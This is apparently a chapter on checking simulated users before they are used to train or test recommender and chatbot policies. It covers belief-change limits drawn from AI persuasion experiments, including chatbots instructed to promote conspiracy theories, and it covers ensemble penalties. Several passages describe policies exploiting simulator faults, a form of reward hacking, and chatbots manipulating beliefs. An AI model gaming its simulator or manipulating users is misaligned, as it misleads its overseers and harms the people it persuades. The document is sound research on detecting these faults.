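A cap on viewing time can make an obvious simulator error believable. The straight-line model of viewing time predicted 40*x* + 3.3 minutes at recommendation intensity *x*, while real viewing peaked at 45 minutes and then fell to zero. Suppose the team caps viewing at 120 minutes because almost nobody in its data watches longer. If the policy also loses its reward for hitting the cap, it will settle just below, at about *x* = 2.9, where the model predicts 119 minutes and the real viewer watches for about 6. Without the cap, the policy would have reached 1,603 minutes, and somebody would have noticed the error.

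A better approach is to use the cap as an alarm, recording the uncapped value and how often the policy approaches the cap. The team can also move the cap and retrain. If viewing rises from 119 to 149 minutes when the cap goes from 120 to 150, the cap is determining the result. Under the real response curve, viewing would stay at 45 minutes with either cap. Penalising the policy for unusual actions is a separate remedy, but it doesn't correct the simulator's response curve either.

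Caps can also hide a real effect. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compared algorithmically curated timelines with chronological ones on a simulated social network. Curated timelines could increase activity, but the cap on simulated users' actions masked this, because users who had reached the cap could not do more. *Beyond States* (2026) also limits activity. Its simulated web searchers reuse the queries from a real session and stop when these run out, so they can never make more queries than the real person did. The simulator can still be useful for studying clicks, but it cannot show that a policy makes people search for longer.

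### A month of acceptable sessions

A sequence can be implausible as a whole even if every step passes a test. Suppose a team rewards a policy for minutes watched but cancels the reward if any session, break or day fails a test. Each session and break must have a rank-based p-value of at least 0.01 against 999 human examples, and daily viewing must stay under 1,080 minutes to leave time for sleep.

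The policy finds a cycle of 175 minutes of viewing followed by a 65-minute break. In the human data, 14 sessions lasted at least 175 minutes and 119 breaks lasted 65 minutes or less. The cycle takes four hours, so it repeats six times a day.

| Test | Simulated viewer | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 175 minutes, *p* = 0.015 | *p* at least 0.01 | Pass |
| One break | 65 minutes, *p* = 0.12 | *p* at least 0.01 | Pass |
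| One day | 1,050 minutes | 1,080 minutes | Pass |
| Longest break in 30 days | 65 minutes | Long enough for a night's sleep | Fail |

The viewer has watched for 525 hours in a month without ever being away for more than 65 minutes. Each session and each break is unusual but possible for a person. The daily total leaves more than six hours for sleep, but they are split across six breaks.

The team could add a rule requiring one six-hour break a day. But if the policy can still keep the other breaks short enough, it will move most of the viewing into the remaining 18 hours, and the team will need another rule for the next implausible pattern. Comparing whole months of simulated use with whole months of real use is more reliable, using total viewing, the longest break and the number of days without any use. A few real people watch for most of the day, so even this comparison cannot settle every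 case.

It also needs far more data. If the 999 sessions came from 37 people who each had 27 sessions that month, the team has only 37 months of human records. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/38, or about 0.026, so no simulated month could fail at the 0.01 limit, however strange it was. To test months as strictly as it tested sessions, the team would need a month of records from each of 999 people.

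## Limits on how fast a simulated user may change belief

There is no physical limit on how far a person's belief can move in a ten-minute conversation, as there is on how long they can watch videos in a day. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control behaviour. After a chat with GPT-4o, instructed to argue for the claim, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second chat that corrected the first. A researcher who saw those three numbers from a simulated user would probably attribute them to a fault in the simulator.

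A limit on belief change therefore has to come from data on people, and it works better for groups than for single users. It also has to cover the size of each change, how often people change their minds at all, whether the change lasts, and what happens when somebody argues the opposite case, because a simulator can be wrong about any of these.

### How far a conversation moves people

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief from 0 to 100, where 50 meant uncertain. Everyone in the analysis started above 50. GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the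 control group, and 27.4% of the treated group ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points.

The estimated drop in belief ranged from about 7 to 21 points across different kinds of participant, and was about 6 points among those who said the theory was extremely important to them. The drop also lasted in the first experiment, where average belief did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and follow-ups ten days and two months later.

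In 2026, *Science* warned that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and its summary still gives a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (Retraction Watch, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The main effect therefore looks sound, but the 27.4% comes from the original analysis, and a team should recalculate it from the corrected data before basing a limit on it.

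Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a similar design to measure persuasion in both directions. Each of their 3,996 participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it.

| Chatbot | People | Change when arguing against | Change when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | −12.9 | +11.9 |
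| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 across four models | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | (same experiment) | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | (same experiment) | −18.5 | +20.9 |

The fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories it was instructed to promote. Belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

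Individual changes varied widely around the averages. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. If the two groups were about equal in size, the confidence intervals imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 24 points in the first group and 17 in the second. People with more trust in AI moved further in either direction, while frequent users of AI moved less. Age, race, religiosity and political identity were not reliably linked to how far people moved.

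These results make some intuitive limits look much too strict. In the invented nuclear-power example, the team treated a shift of more than 3 points on a ten-point scale as implausible, which is about 33 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That limit may be reasonable for a firm opponent who has read one message, but it would reject the shifts of at least one real person in fourteen if applied to unsure people after a whole conversation.

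The right limit also depends on the persuader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training a model further to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its prompt by as much as 27%. An ordinary chatbot that moves people by 10 points might therefore move them by 15 after such training. A policy rewarded for changing beliefs gets this kind of training, so a limit based on an ordinary chatbot will reject some real effects.

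Studies also measure belief change against different baselines. The 2024 figures are differences from a control group, while the 2026 conspiracy experiments had no control group and compared belief before and after the conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some people talked to a chatbot that argued for immigration, some watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making the case, and others watched an unrelated video. A team has to build the same comparison into its simulation before it can use a study's result as a limit. The share of people who cross the midpoint is even harder to use as a limit, because it depends on where they start. A simulator whose users all start at 55 will produce many more crossings than one whose users start at 85, even if both groups respond to arguments exactly as people do.

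### Four tests and their pass marks

Suppose a team wants to check a simulator before using it to study a chatbot that promotes false claims. It creates 200 simulated users with the same starting beliefs as the people in the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, and gives them the same kind of conversation. Before and after, it asks them the same question outside the conversation and has them rate their belief from 0 to 100. The team needs these ratings because the transcript alone can miss changes in belief. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), language-model agents tried to persuade one another on a simulated social network, but rarely mentioned the changes that showed up when researchers questioned them separately.

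The first test measures how far beliefs move. In the human sample, 7% of people moved at least 40 points towards the claim. The simulator passes if between 3% and 11% of its users do the same, a range that allows for chance in both samples. The lower bound matters because testing with a simulator that had no highly persuadable users would miss harm to the people most at risk.

The second limit covers how often users change belief at all. The team counts a user as unmoved if their rating stays within 5 points of where it started. If 30% of 200 volunteers were unmoved in the team's own pilot, the simulator passes when between 21% and 39% of its users are unmoved. The team also runs the neutral control conversation described earlier, which should leave nearly everyone unmoved.

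To test whether a change lasts, the team ends the session, starts a new one with whatever memory the simulator normally carries over, and asks about the belief again. Some simulators will fail because they rebuild each user from the original profile, which erases the change. In the 2024 study, the average effect at follow-up was 12.7 points, or 76% of the original 16.8, even assuming that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their old belief. A reasonable pass mark is therefore that simulated users keep at least three quarters of the average change. This baseline comes from conversations that argued against conspiracy theories. There is no equivalent figure for the false beliefs in the 2026 experiments, because the researchers corrected them straight away, and neither study covers the months of chatbot use in which some people have formed delusions.

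The remaining test concerns simulated users who change back, as real people can. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that the chatbot had misled them and had another chatbot rebut the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. A reversal alone therefore does not make a simulated user implausible, especially after the user learns of a deception.

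A better sign of trouble is a simulated user who adopts the view of whoever spoke last. The team can have one chatbot argue for the claim and another against it, reverse the order for half of the users, and compare the average final ratings. People in the experiment started at about 55 and ended at about 69 after hearing only the case for the theory, or 43 after hearing only the case against. If they forgot the first of two conversations entirely, the average final ratings for the two orders would differ by about 26 points. People presumably remember something, so a simulator fails if the gap exceeds 26 points. A pilot with volunteers would probably justify a stricter limit.

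*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* reports that when two agents argued opposite sides over ten rounds, 57.8% of the agents based on GPT-4o started near neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with a single persuader. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 69.6%. These results are a reason to run this test, but they do not establish a fault, because the study had no human comparison group and people who hear two good opposing arguments may waver too.

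### One transcript and two hundred

In an invented transcript, the simulated user is a bus driver who rates the claim that the local council hid water test results at 55. The chatbot describes a leaked laboratory report, and the rating rises to 61. It mentions sick neighbours, and the rating rises to 64. Its third message only thanks the driver for agreeing, but the rating jumps to 97. In a new session, the driver rates the claim at 95. Another chatbot then argues that the council published everything, and the rating falls to 12.

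The driver's belief moved 42 points, as much as the most persuadable 7% of people. In the next session, 40 of those points (95%) remained. The 83-point fall is very large, but the participant who was worried about chemtrails fell by 89. All of the overall changes are within the range of real people, so they are not grounds for failing the simulator on this transcript.

The third message is more suspicious, because it contains no argument and produced 33 of the 42 points. The published experiments compare belief before and after whole conversations, so they can't provide a limit for one message. But the team can rerun the conversation without the message, or show the message to volunteers. It can also look at all 200 users.

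| Test | Pass mark | Simulated users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least 40 points towards the claim | 3% to 11% | 15.5% | Fail |
| Stayed within 5 points | 21% to 39% | 6% | Fail |
| Average change kept in a new session | At least 75% | 94% | Pass |
| Gap between the two orders | At most 26 points | 34 points | Fail |

The simulated users' average change was 13.5 points, almost exactly the human average of 13.6, so a team that checked only the average would have approved this simulator. However, 31 of the simulated users moved by about 45 points each, 157 moved by about 8, and 12 did not move.

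### Models that change their minds more often, but by less

Three studies from 2026 compare language models with people who received the same arguments or opinions. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale. Each person read three Reddit comments on a topic and gave a second rating. Six language models then received the same comments, along with the person's starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, and predicted the second rating. This produced 1,173 pairs of human and simulated changes for each model.

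The models changed position more often than people did, but people who changed moved further. When cases with no change are included, the average change was slightly larger for the models and varied less. Most of the models also produced too many neutral views and too few strong ones. Pohl and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions may change position because the prompt mentions that they could, though they did not test this.

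The difference matters for manipulation even if the averages match. Suppose a chatbot sends ten messages to users who start at 40 on a 100-point scale. A simulated user has an 80% chance of moving 2 points after each message, while a person has a 10% chance of moving 16 points. Both move by about 16 points on average, but about 97% of the simulated users end above the midpoint, compared with 65% of the people. No simulated user moves more than 20 points, while 26% of the people move at least 32. The simulation therefore exaggerates how many people the chatbot moves past the midpoint and misses the largest changes. It also gives the policy a small reward after almost every message, which makes persistent nudging much easier to learn than with people.

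The study's results show how an average can hide individual errors. GPT-5-Mini's predictions were on average 0.01 points away from people's final views, the smallest bias of the six models, but its typical error for an individual, ignoring direction, was 0.82 points on a scale with a range of 4. Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly larger bias, at 0.02, but a smaller typical error, at 0.64. Llama 3.3 70B did worst on both measures, at 0.12 and 0.90, and was the only model with a statistically significant bias. Some biases on individual topics also cancelled out when the researchers combined the topics.

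Some individual error is unavoidable, because people are hard to predict. When the models ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, their rankings had essentially no correlation with those of the people they were simulating. But people also disagreed a great deal with one another, so another person might not have done much better. It is more worrying that each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person it was simulating. A policy that finds an argument the model ranks highly can therefore use it successfully on nearly every simulated user, although real people would be divided.

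The models also depended heavily on being given people's actual initial views. When they had to guess these from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six guessed badly, and the final views they simulated differed significantly from the human ones. Leaving out demographics and personality made no consistent difference. This fits Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' finding that most demographic traits did not predict who was persuadable. Making a simulated user older, more religious or more conservative is therefore a poor way to represent a stubborn person.

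In a long simulation, the real starting view is available only for the first exchange. Pohl and colleagues warn of simulation drift, in which the simulated beliefs gradually move away from those for which the model's updates are realistic. Their experiment covered only one update, so it does not show how fast the beliefs drift. A policy trained over 50 exchanges would depend on that rate. A team could measure it by asking volunteers for their beliefs at several points in a conversation of the same length.

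### How the wording of the prompt changes gullibility

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used arguments whose effect on a real person was already known. People post opinions on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView for others to challenge, and they award a symbol to any reply that changes their view. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned the symbol. Eight language models then judged each reply separately.

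In one version of the prompt, the model played the writer of the post and decided whether the reply had changed its own view. In the other, it predicted, as an outside observer, whether the reply would change the writer's view.

When playing the writer, the models disagreed with the real outcome in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They made different kinds of mistakes. GLM-4.7 was too resistant, and its errors were mainly rejections of replies that had persuaded the real writer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was too receptive, tending to accept replies that had not persuaded the writer. MiniMax-M2.5 made both mistakes about equally often. Of the eight models, three were too resistant, four were too receptive and one was balanced.

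Changing to the observer's point of view made every model more resistant. The change was most dramatic for Gemini.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Playing the writer | Observing the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted replies that had persuaded the writer | 84% | 24% |
| Accepted replies that had not | 75% | 17% |
| Accepted overall | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong overall | 46% | 47% |

These percentages follow from the error counts that Chen and colleagues report, since exactly half of the replies had succeeded. The prompt reduced the share of arguments that the same model accepted from four in five to one in five. The model became no better at telling which arguments worked, so its judgement was no more human than before.

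Chen and colleagues think that playing the writer encourages a model to be agreeable, because the challenge arrives as a message addressed to it. This is plausible, but it does not explain why some models were already too stubborn in that role. Smaller changes in wording can matter too. In Pohl and colleagues' study, simulated users based on Gemini 3 Flash lowered their support for a universal basic income by 0.54 points when the topic appeared as a statement in favour of it, but by only 0.05 when it appeared as a statement against. People lowered theirs by similar amounts, 0.43 and 0.36.

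The models also responded to different features of an argument than people did. Replies that brought in words and ideas absent from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. Confident wording helped persuade people but had no reliable effect on the models. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of people, compared with 24% for the average model, but only about 60 replies (1%) were purely emotional. If that gap is real, simulating users with these models would understate the danger of emotional appeals.

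The data are a limited human baseline because people who post on this forum have asked others to change their minds, and some who withheld the symbol may have been persuaded later in the discussion. The correct acceptance rate is also 50% only because the researchers chose equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies. The study can show that a prompt makes a model more or less gullible, but a team needs other data to determine how often a simulated user should give in.

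### Digital twins and other people's opinions

The third comparison is about social pressure. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier experiment in which people rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel from 0 to 4, saw other participants' ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each of 341 people by giving a language model the person's demographic details and personality scores. The twins went through the same three rounds, which produced 1,023 cases for each of 12 models.

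The twins generally changed their ratings more than people did. The researchers also measured conformity by correlating each change with the gap between the starting rating and the others' average rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for the smallest Llama model, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. The exception was Qwen3-4B, which showed no sign of following the group, with a correlation of −0.02.

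This looks like good evidence that most simulated users are too conformist, but the measure subtracts the starting rating from both of the quantities it compares, which can produce a correlation without any conformity. If a twin's ratings were random and unrelated to the group's, a high first rating would tend to be above the group's average and to be followed by a lower one. If the first rating, the second rating and the group's average all varied equally, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. The second prompt included each twin's earlier rating and reason, so the answers were probably not that random. Still, the models ran at a setting that increases random variation, so part of the apparent conformity may be inconsistency. Showing the twins a false set of group opinions would separate conformity from inconsistency, because only conformist twins would move toward the false opinions.

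The twins also started with the wrong beliefs. People's first ratings averaged 2.25, while the models' averages ranged from 0.86 to 3.10. Models that reason before answering tended to disagree with the statements, perhaps because two thirds of the statements were false and the models recognised the false ones. A twin that starts far from the group has more room to move towards it, so some of the excess change may come from the wrong starting belief rather than gullibility. Pohl and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each model the person's real starting view, so their evidence about the change itself is stronger.

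### Choosing a simulator after setting the limits

Simulated users can be too gullible or too stubborn. Across the three comparisons, models changed their views too often in one study and mostly conformed too much in another, but in the study of ChangeMyView several were too stubborn, and all of them became too stubborn when the prompt changed. A team therefore can't discount every manipulation finding by some amount and treat a failure to manipulate as reassuring. Someone who wants to find manipulation can choose a receptive model to play the user, and someone who wants to avoid finding it can choose a stubborn one. A researcher who adjusts the prompt until the results "look right" may make the same choice without noticing.

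The team should set the pass marks before it chooses the model and prompt, and should test the simulator on arguments that have human responses but weren't used for tuning. It can then run the finished policy once with a prompt that makes simulated users receptive and once with a prompt that makes them resistant. If the policy shifts beliefs by 20 points in receptive users and 2 points in resistant ones, the result depends mainly on the prompt, and the team has little basis for claiming that the policy would or wouldn't persuade real people. If the shifts are 14 and 11 points, the prompt is a less likely explanation, although both versions of the simulator may share a fault.

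Adjusting a simulator until its average acceptance rate matches the human one does not make its individual judgments accurate, as Gemini's two prompts show. Mixing the two versions equally would give an acceptance rate of 50%, exactly the human rate in that sample, but the mixture would still misjudge about 46% of the arguments. A policy trained on it would learn to persuade the half of the simulated users who accept almost anything.

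## Ensembles and user models held out of training

A team that runs its policy once with receptive simulated users and once with resistant ones is comparing two user models. Researchers use such comparisons in two main ways. During training, they can predict each response with an ensemble of several user models of the same people and lower the policy's reward wherever the models disagree. After training, they can test the finished policy on a held-out simulator, a user model that was not used in training. Both methods depend on the user models making different mistakes, which is hard to arrange.

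### Lowering the reward where user models disagree

The usual formula for a disagreement penalty is

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the predicted reward for action *a* in state *s*, *u* is the spread of the models' predictions, and λ sets how much the policy pays for each unit of spread.

Suppose five user models predict viewing time for two feeds. For a feed of familiar programmes, they predict 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 minutes. For a feed that narrows to a single obsession, they predict 30, 45, 60, 140 and 225. The averages are 50 and 100 minutes, so a policy trained on the average would choose the obsessive feed. The standard deviations are 1.4 and 73 minutes. If each feed's score is its average minus λ times its standard deviation, then with λ = 1 the familiar feed scores 48.6 and the obsessive one 26.9, and the policy chooses the familiar feed. With λ = 0.5,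 the scores are 49.3 and 63.4, and it chooses the obsessive one. The choice changes at a λ of about 0.7, and the team cannot determine from the logs whether λ should be above or below that value.

It is sensible for an engineer who wants a working recommender to avoid the obsessive feed, but that feed may be what a team studying manipulation is looking for. The spread in the models' predictions shows only that the data don't determine how people would respond to it. The team should therefore train one policy with the penalty and one without. If both manipulate, the finding doesn't depend on predictions that differ between models. If only the unpenalised policy manipulates, the finding lacks support but has not been refuted.

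### From robots to recommenders

The use of ensembles comes from model-based reinforcement learning. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) proposed training several neural networks on the collected data and drawing each simulated step from one of them at random, so that a policy could not rely on the quirks of any single network. It also used the ensemble to decide when to stop training the policy. The method performed as well as the best model-free algorithms with a hundredth as much data from the real environment.

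In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used the penalty for systems that learn only from a fixed set of records. They proved that a policy's real return is at least as high as its penalised return in the model if two conditions hold. First, *u* must never be smaller than the model's true error at that step, measured in total variation distance. Second, λ must be γ*R*/(1 − γ), with γ and *R* as in the simulation lemma. By the same reasoning as in that lemma, an error of size *u* can lower the return by at most λ*u*, so deducting λ*u* at every step covers the worst case.

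The guarantee requires a large λ. With γ = 0.99 and *R* = 1, λ is 99, so one percentage point of model error cancels 0.99 of a possible reward of 1. Engineers normally give up the guarantee and tune λ by trial.

The other condition is a bigger problem, because nobody can compute the model's true error about people it has no data on. Yu and colleagues used the largest variance that any member of the ensemble predicted as a stand-in, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes two alternatives, the largest disagreement between members and the standard deviation of the ensemble.

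Whether to penalize predicted variance or disagreement between ensemble members matters more for models of people than for models of robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates uncertainty due to a lack of data from randomness in the environment, and says the penalty should reflect the former. A model of fickle users will predict high variance however much data it has. If the penalty is based on that variance, a policy can reduce the penalty by making users more predictable, which is a bad incentive in a study of manipulation. Disagreement is therefore a better basis for the penalty.

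*Sim2Rec* (2023), one adaptation of these ideas to recommender systems, uses a set of simulators that cover different patterns of behaviour and trains a policy to infer from a user's responses which pattern that user follows. Its experiments included the ride-hailing platform DidiChuxing. Such a policy can adapt to a real person who resembles one of the simulated users. It could also learn to identify users who can be gamed and treat them differently, so a team studying manipulation should report results for each type of user.

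In *DARLR*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on datasets including KuaiRec, an unusually complete record of how 1,411 people responded to almost every one of 3,327 short videos. The researchers can therefore nearly always look up a person's real response to a video the policy recommends. A session lasted at most 30 videos and ended early if the policy repeated a category within four recommendations.

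| Training method | Total reward | Reward per video | Videos per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| User model, no penalty (MBPO) | 12.0 | 0.77 | 15.6 |
| Uncertainty penalty (MOPO) | 11.4 | 0.89 | 12.8 |
| Penalty plus a bonus for variety (DORL) | 20.5 | 0.77 | 26.7 |
| User model corrected during training (DARLR) | 35.2 | 1.26 | 27.4 |
| Real responses used in training | 36.7 | 1.56 | 23.6 |

The plain penalty improved the average recommendation but made the policy repeat itself sooner, so the total did not improve. On the other three datasets, the penalty made almost no difference. DARLR keeps re-estimating each user's responses from those of similar users, and raises the penalty when an estimate changes sharply and is not based on a representative group of users. An earlier method, ROLeR, corrects the estimates only once, before training, and still reached 33.2. Correcting the user model therefore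 seems to help much more than penalising its uncertainty.

None of this tests for manipulation. A policy can't change anyone's taste in this test, because each person's recorded response to a video is the same whatever the policy showed them beforehand.

*Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) uses a single diffusion model as its user model instead of an ensemble. A diffusion model builds each prediction from random noise, so repeated runs give different answers, and their variance can serve as *u*. This avoids training several models, but the variance does not reveal a mistake that the model makes in every run.

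### When every model makes the same mistake

Ordinary ensembles can have the same problem. The straight-line model of viewing time, for example, predicts 1,603 minutes at the highest intensity for a viewer who has actually left. To estimate the model's uncertainty, an engineer might draw several samples of 100,000 viewers from the logs and fit a line to each. If individual viewing varies by about 20 minutes around the average, the lines' predictions at that intensity have a standard deviation of only about 9 minutes. With λ = 1, the penalised reward is still 1,594 minutes. With samples of a million viewers, the standard deviation falls below 3 minutes, so more data of the same kind makes the lines agree more closely on the same absurd figure.

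Let each model's error have variance σ², and let *c* be the correlation between the errors of any two models. If a team averages *K* models, the variance of the average's error is

σ²(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*K*),

while the expected variance between the models is only σ²(1 − *c*). With ten models and a correlation of 0.9, the average is wrong by about 0.95σ and the models differ by about 0.32σ. The disagreement then understates the error by a factor of three. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, because the shared part of the error does not shrink.

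Suppose the engineer replaces the samples with two models fitted to the full logs, a straight line and a curve with a squared term. At the highest intensity, the line predicts 1,603 minutes and the curve predicts zero because the viewer has left. Their average and standard deviation are both about 802, so with λ = 1 the penalised reward is zero. With two models and λ = 1, the penalised reward always equals the lower prediction, which is a mild form of judging a policy by its worst-case user model. The policy now settles at an intensity of 1.5, the real peak.

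This works so well because the curve happens to have the right shape, which nobody modelling real people could count on. But any model that fitted the logs and extrapolated differently, even incorrectly, would have shown that the logs do not determine what happens at high intensity.

Recommender logs also cause errors that user models share. *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes two. User models tend to overrate whatever was popular when the logs were made, and the usual correction can backfire because popularity changes. Pumpkins and Christmas trees may be equally popular over a year, but not in the same week. Many user models are also trained on examples that count items the user never saw as disliked, so they all tend to underrate unfamiliar content. If a harmful kind of content is new to the service, every model in the ensemble may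 predict that nobody would watch it, and the policy will never learn to recommend it.

### Different data, structures and assumptions

Drawing random samples from one set of logs is a weak way to vary the data. Records from different periods, from services with different policies, or from experiments that showed people items at random work better. KuaiRand, another of the DARLR datasets, comes from a video service that inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds. People's responses to the random videos provide evidence for fitting a model to content that the service's normal policy would not have picked for them.

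The user models should also differ in structure. *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines three such models. A language model lists reasons why somebody might like or dislike each item. One user model counts matches between those reasons and the reasons attached to items in the user's history, another compares the two sets by meaning, and the third is a neural network trained on interaction histories. The policy receives a reward of 1 if at least two of the three predict a like, and 0 otherwise.

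In one example, a user has disliked a loud, crowded restaurant, and the policy recommends another loud one. The neural network predicts a like, but the other two models predict a dislike, so the ensemble correctly gives the policy no reward. The policy then recommends a bakery that shares no listed reasons with the user's history. This leaves the keyword model with a tie, which it breaks at random by predicting a like. The neural network also predicts a like, so the policy receives a reward that depended on the random tie-break.

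Two of the three models also rely on the same lists of reasons, so if the language model describes a restaurant wrongly, they can both be wrong and outvote the third. The ensemble predicted real likes slightly better than two earlier simulators, with an AUC of 0.674 compared with 0.658 and 0.643, where 0.5 is chance. Policies also earned more reward in the new simulator. The comparison lists this as an advantage, but it isn't evidence of realism, since policies would also earn more reward in a simulator that is easier to exploit.

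Assumptions are the easiest to overlook because they are often in the prompt. *SimRec* (2026), which trains a conversational recommender, notes that a simulated user who knows the target item leaks it into the dialogue, while one with a full profile may drift from its current need. If a team gave the target item to language models from three companies, all three might leak it, and comparing them would not expose the fault. SimRec gives its simulated user only a description of the current need. It also allows the recommender to play the user with the same parameters, which removes the need for a separate user model, but the policy and its user would probably share many of the same errors.

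For manipulation, the assumptions to vary include whether a user can leave, whether a change of belief lasts, and how much flattery helps. The user models do not all have to be realistic. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that realistic users are at least as hard to build as good recommenders, and that models designed for extreme cases can still show the range of a recommender's behaviour. A team might include one viewer who leaves at the first irritation and another who hardly ever leaves. It should report results for such extremes separately, because their average does not describe any user and their spread reflects the designer's choices more than any lack of data.

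To find out whether the models' errors differ, the team needs some human responses to unusual inputs. It can then measure how correlated the errors are on those inputs.

### Twenty-four simulators compared

Simulating users with a different language model may add less variety than the model's name suggests. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users of chat assistants. The researchers extracted each user's goal from 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, then had every simulator pursue those goals with the same assistant. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and scored how differently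 real and simulated users were spread across them, with 0 meaning identical distributions.

Two matched groups of real users differed from each other by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. On coding, the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, and the furthest by 0.608. On writing, the closest was UserLM-8b at 0.411, although its training data overlapped with the test data.

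The simulators were often much closer to one another than to people. The difference was below 0.10 for 30% of simulator pairs, and models from the same company's family were the most alike. UserLM-8b differed most from the rest, by 0.41 on average. If a policy works on three prompted language models, the team may therefore have learned little more than from one.

Mehri and colleagues also tested pairs, choosing at random which simulator would play the user in each conversation.

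| Pair | Coding: better one alone | Coding: pair | Writing: better one alone | Writing: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.466 | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b and gemma-4-31B | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.537 | 0.514 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| gemma-4-31B and UserLM-8b | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.411 | 0.441 |
| gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.545 | 0.572 |

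They conclude that pairing complementary simulators can bring the mixture closer to real users, while pairing similar ones does not help. Complementary pairs helped only some of the time. They paired each of the two most distinctive simulators with four others on both tasks, and the mixture was closer to real users than either simulator alone in 9 of the 16 cases. On the coding task, even the best mixture was about eight times as far from real users as another group of real users was.

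A mixture of simulators can be more realistic and still be easy to exploit. Suppose a manipulative strategy scores 10 on one simulator because of a fault and 4 on the other, while an honest strategy scores 6 on both. Training on an equal mixture favours manipulation, which averages 7. A disagreement penalty with λ = 1 reduces that average to 4, so training favours the honest strategy, which still scores 6. Mixing simulators captures more of how people behave, but the team still has to compare how the simulators respond to the same strategy.

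### A cheaper guard from Taobao

Training several user models takes time and money. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) used a simpler guard in *Virtual-Taobao*, with a single simulator of customers on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They built the simulator from about 400 million search records. The policy is the search engine, and its action *a* is a list of numbers that determines how it ranks products. The simulated customer then buys something, turns the page or leaves, and a purchase earns a reward of 1.

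The researchers noticed that the simulator was more accurate when the new policy resembled the old one. Most past actions had a small norm ‖*a*‖, the length of the list when treated as a vector. Their Action Norm Constraint therefore reduces the reward for unusually large actions:

*r′* = *r* / (1 + ρ · max(‖*a*‖ − μ, 0)).

μ is the action norm at which the reduction begins, and ρ sets how steep it is. They used ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, so the reward is cut to half for an action with a norm of 1.01 and to a quarter for one with a norm of 3.01.

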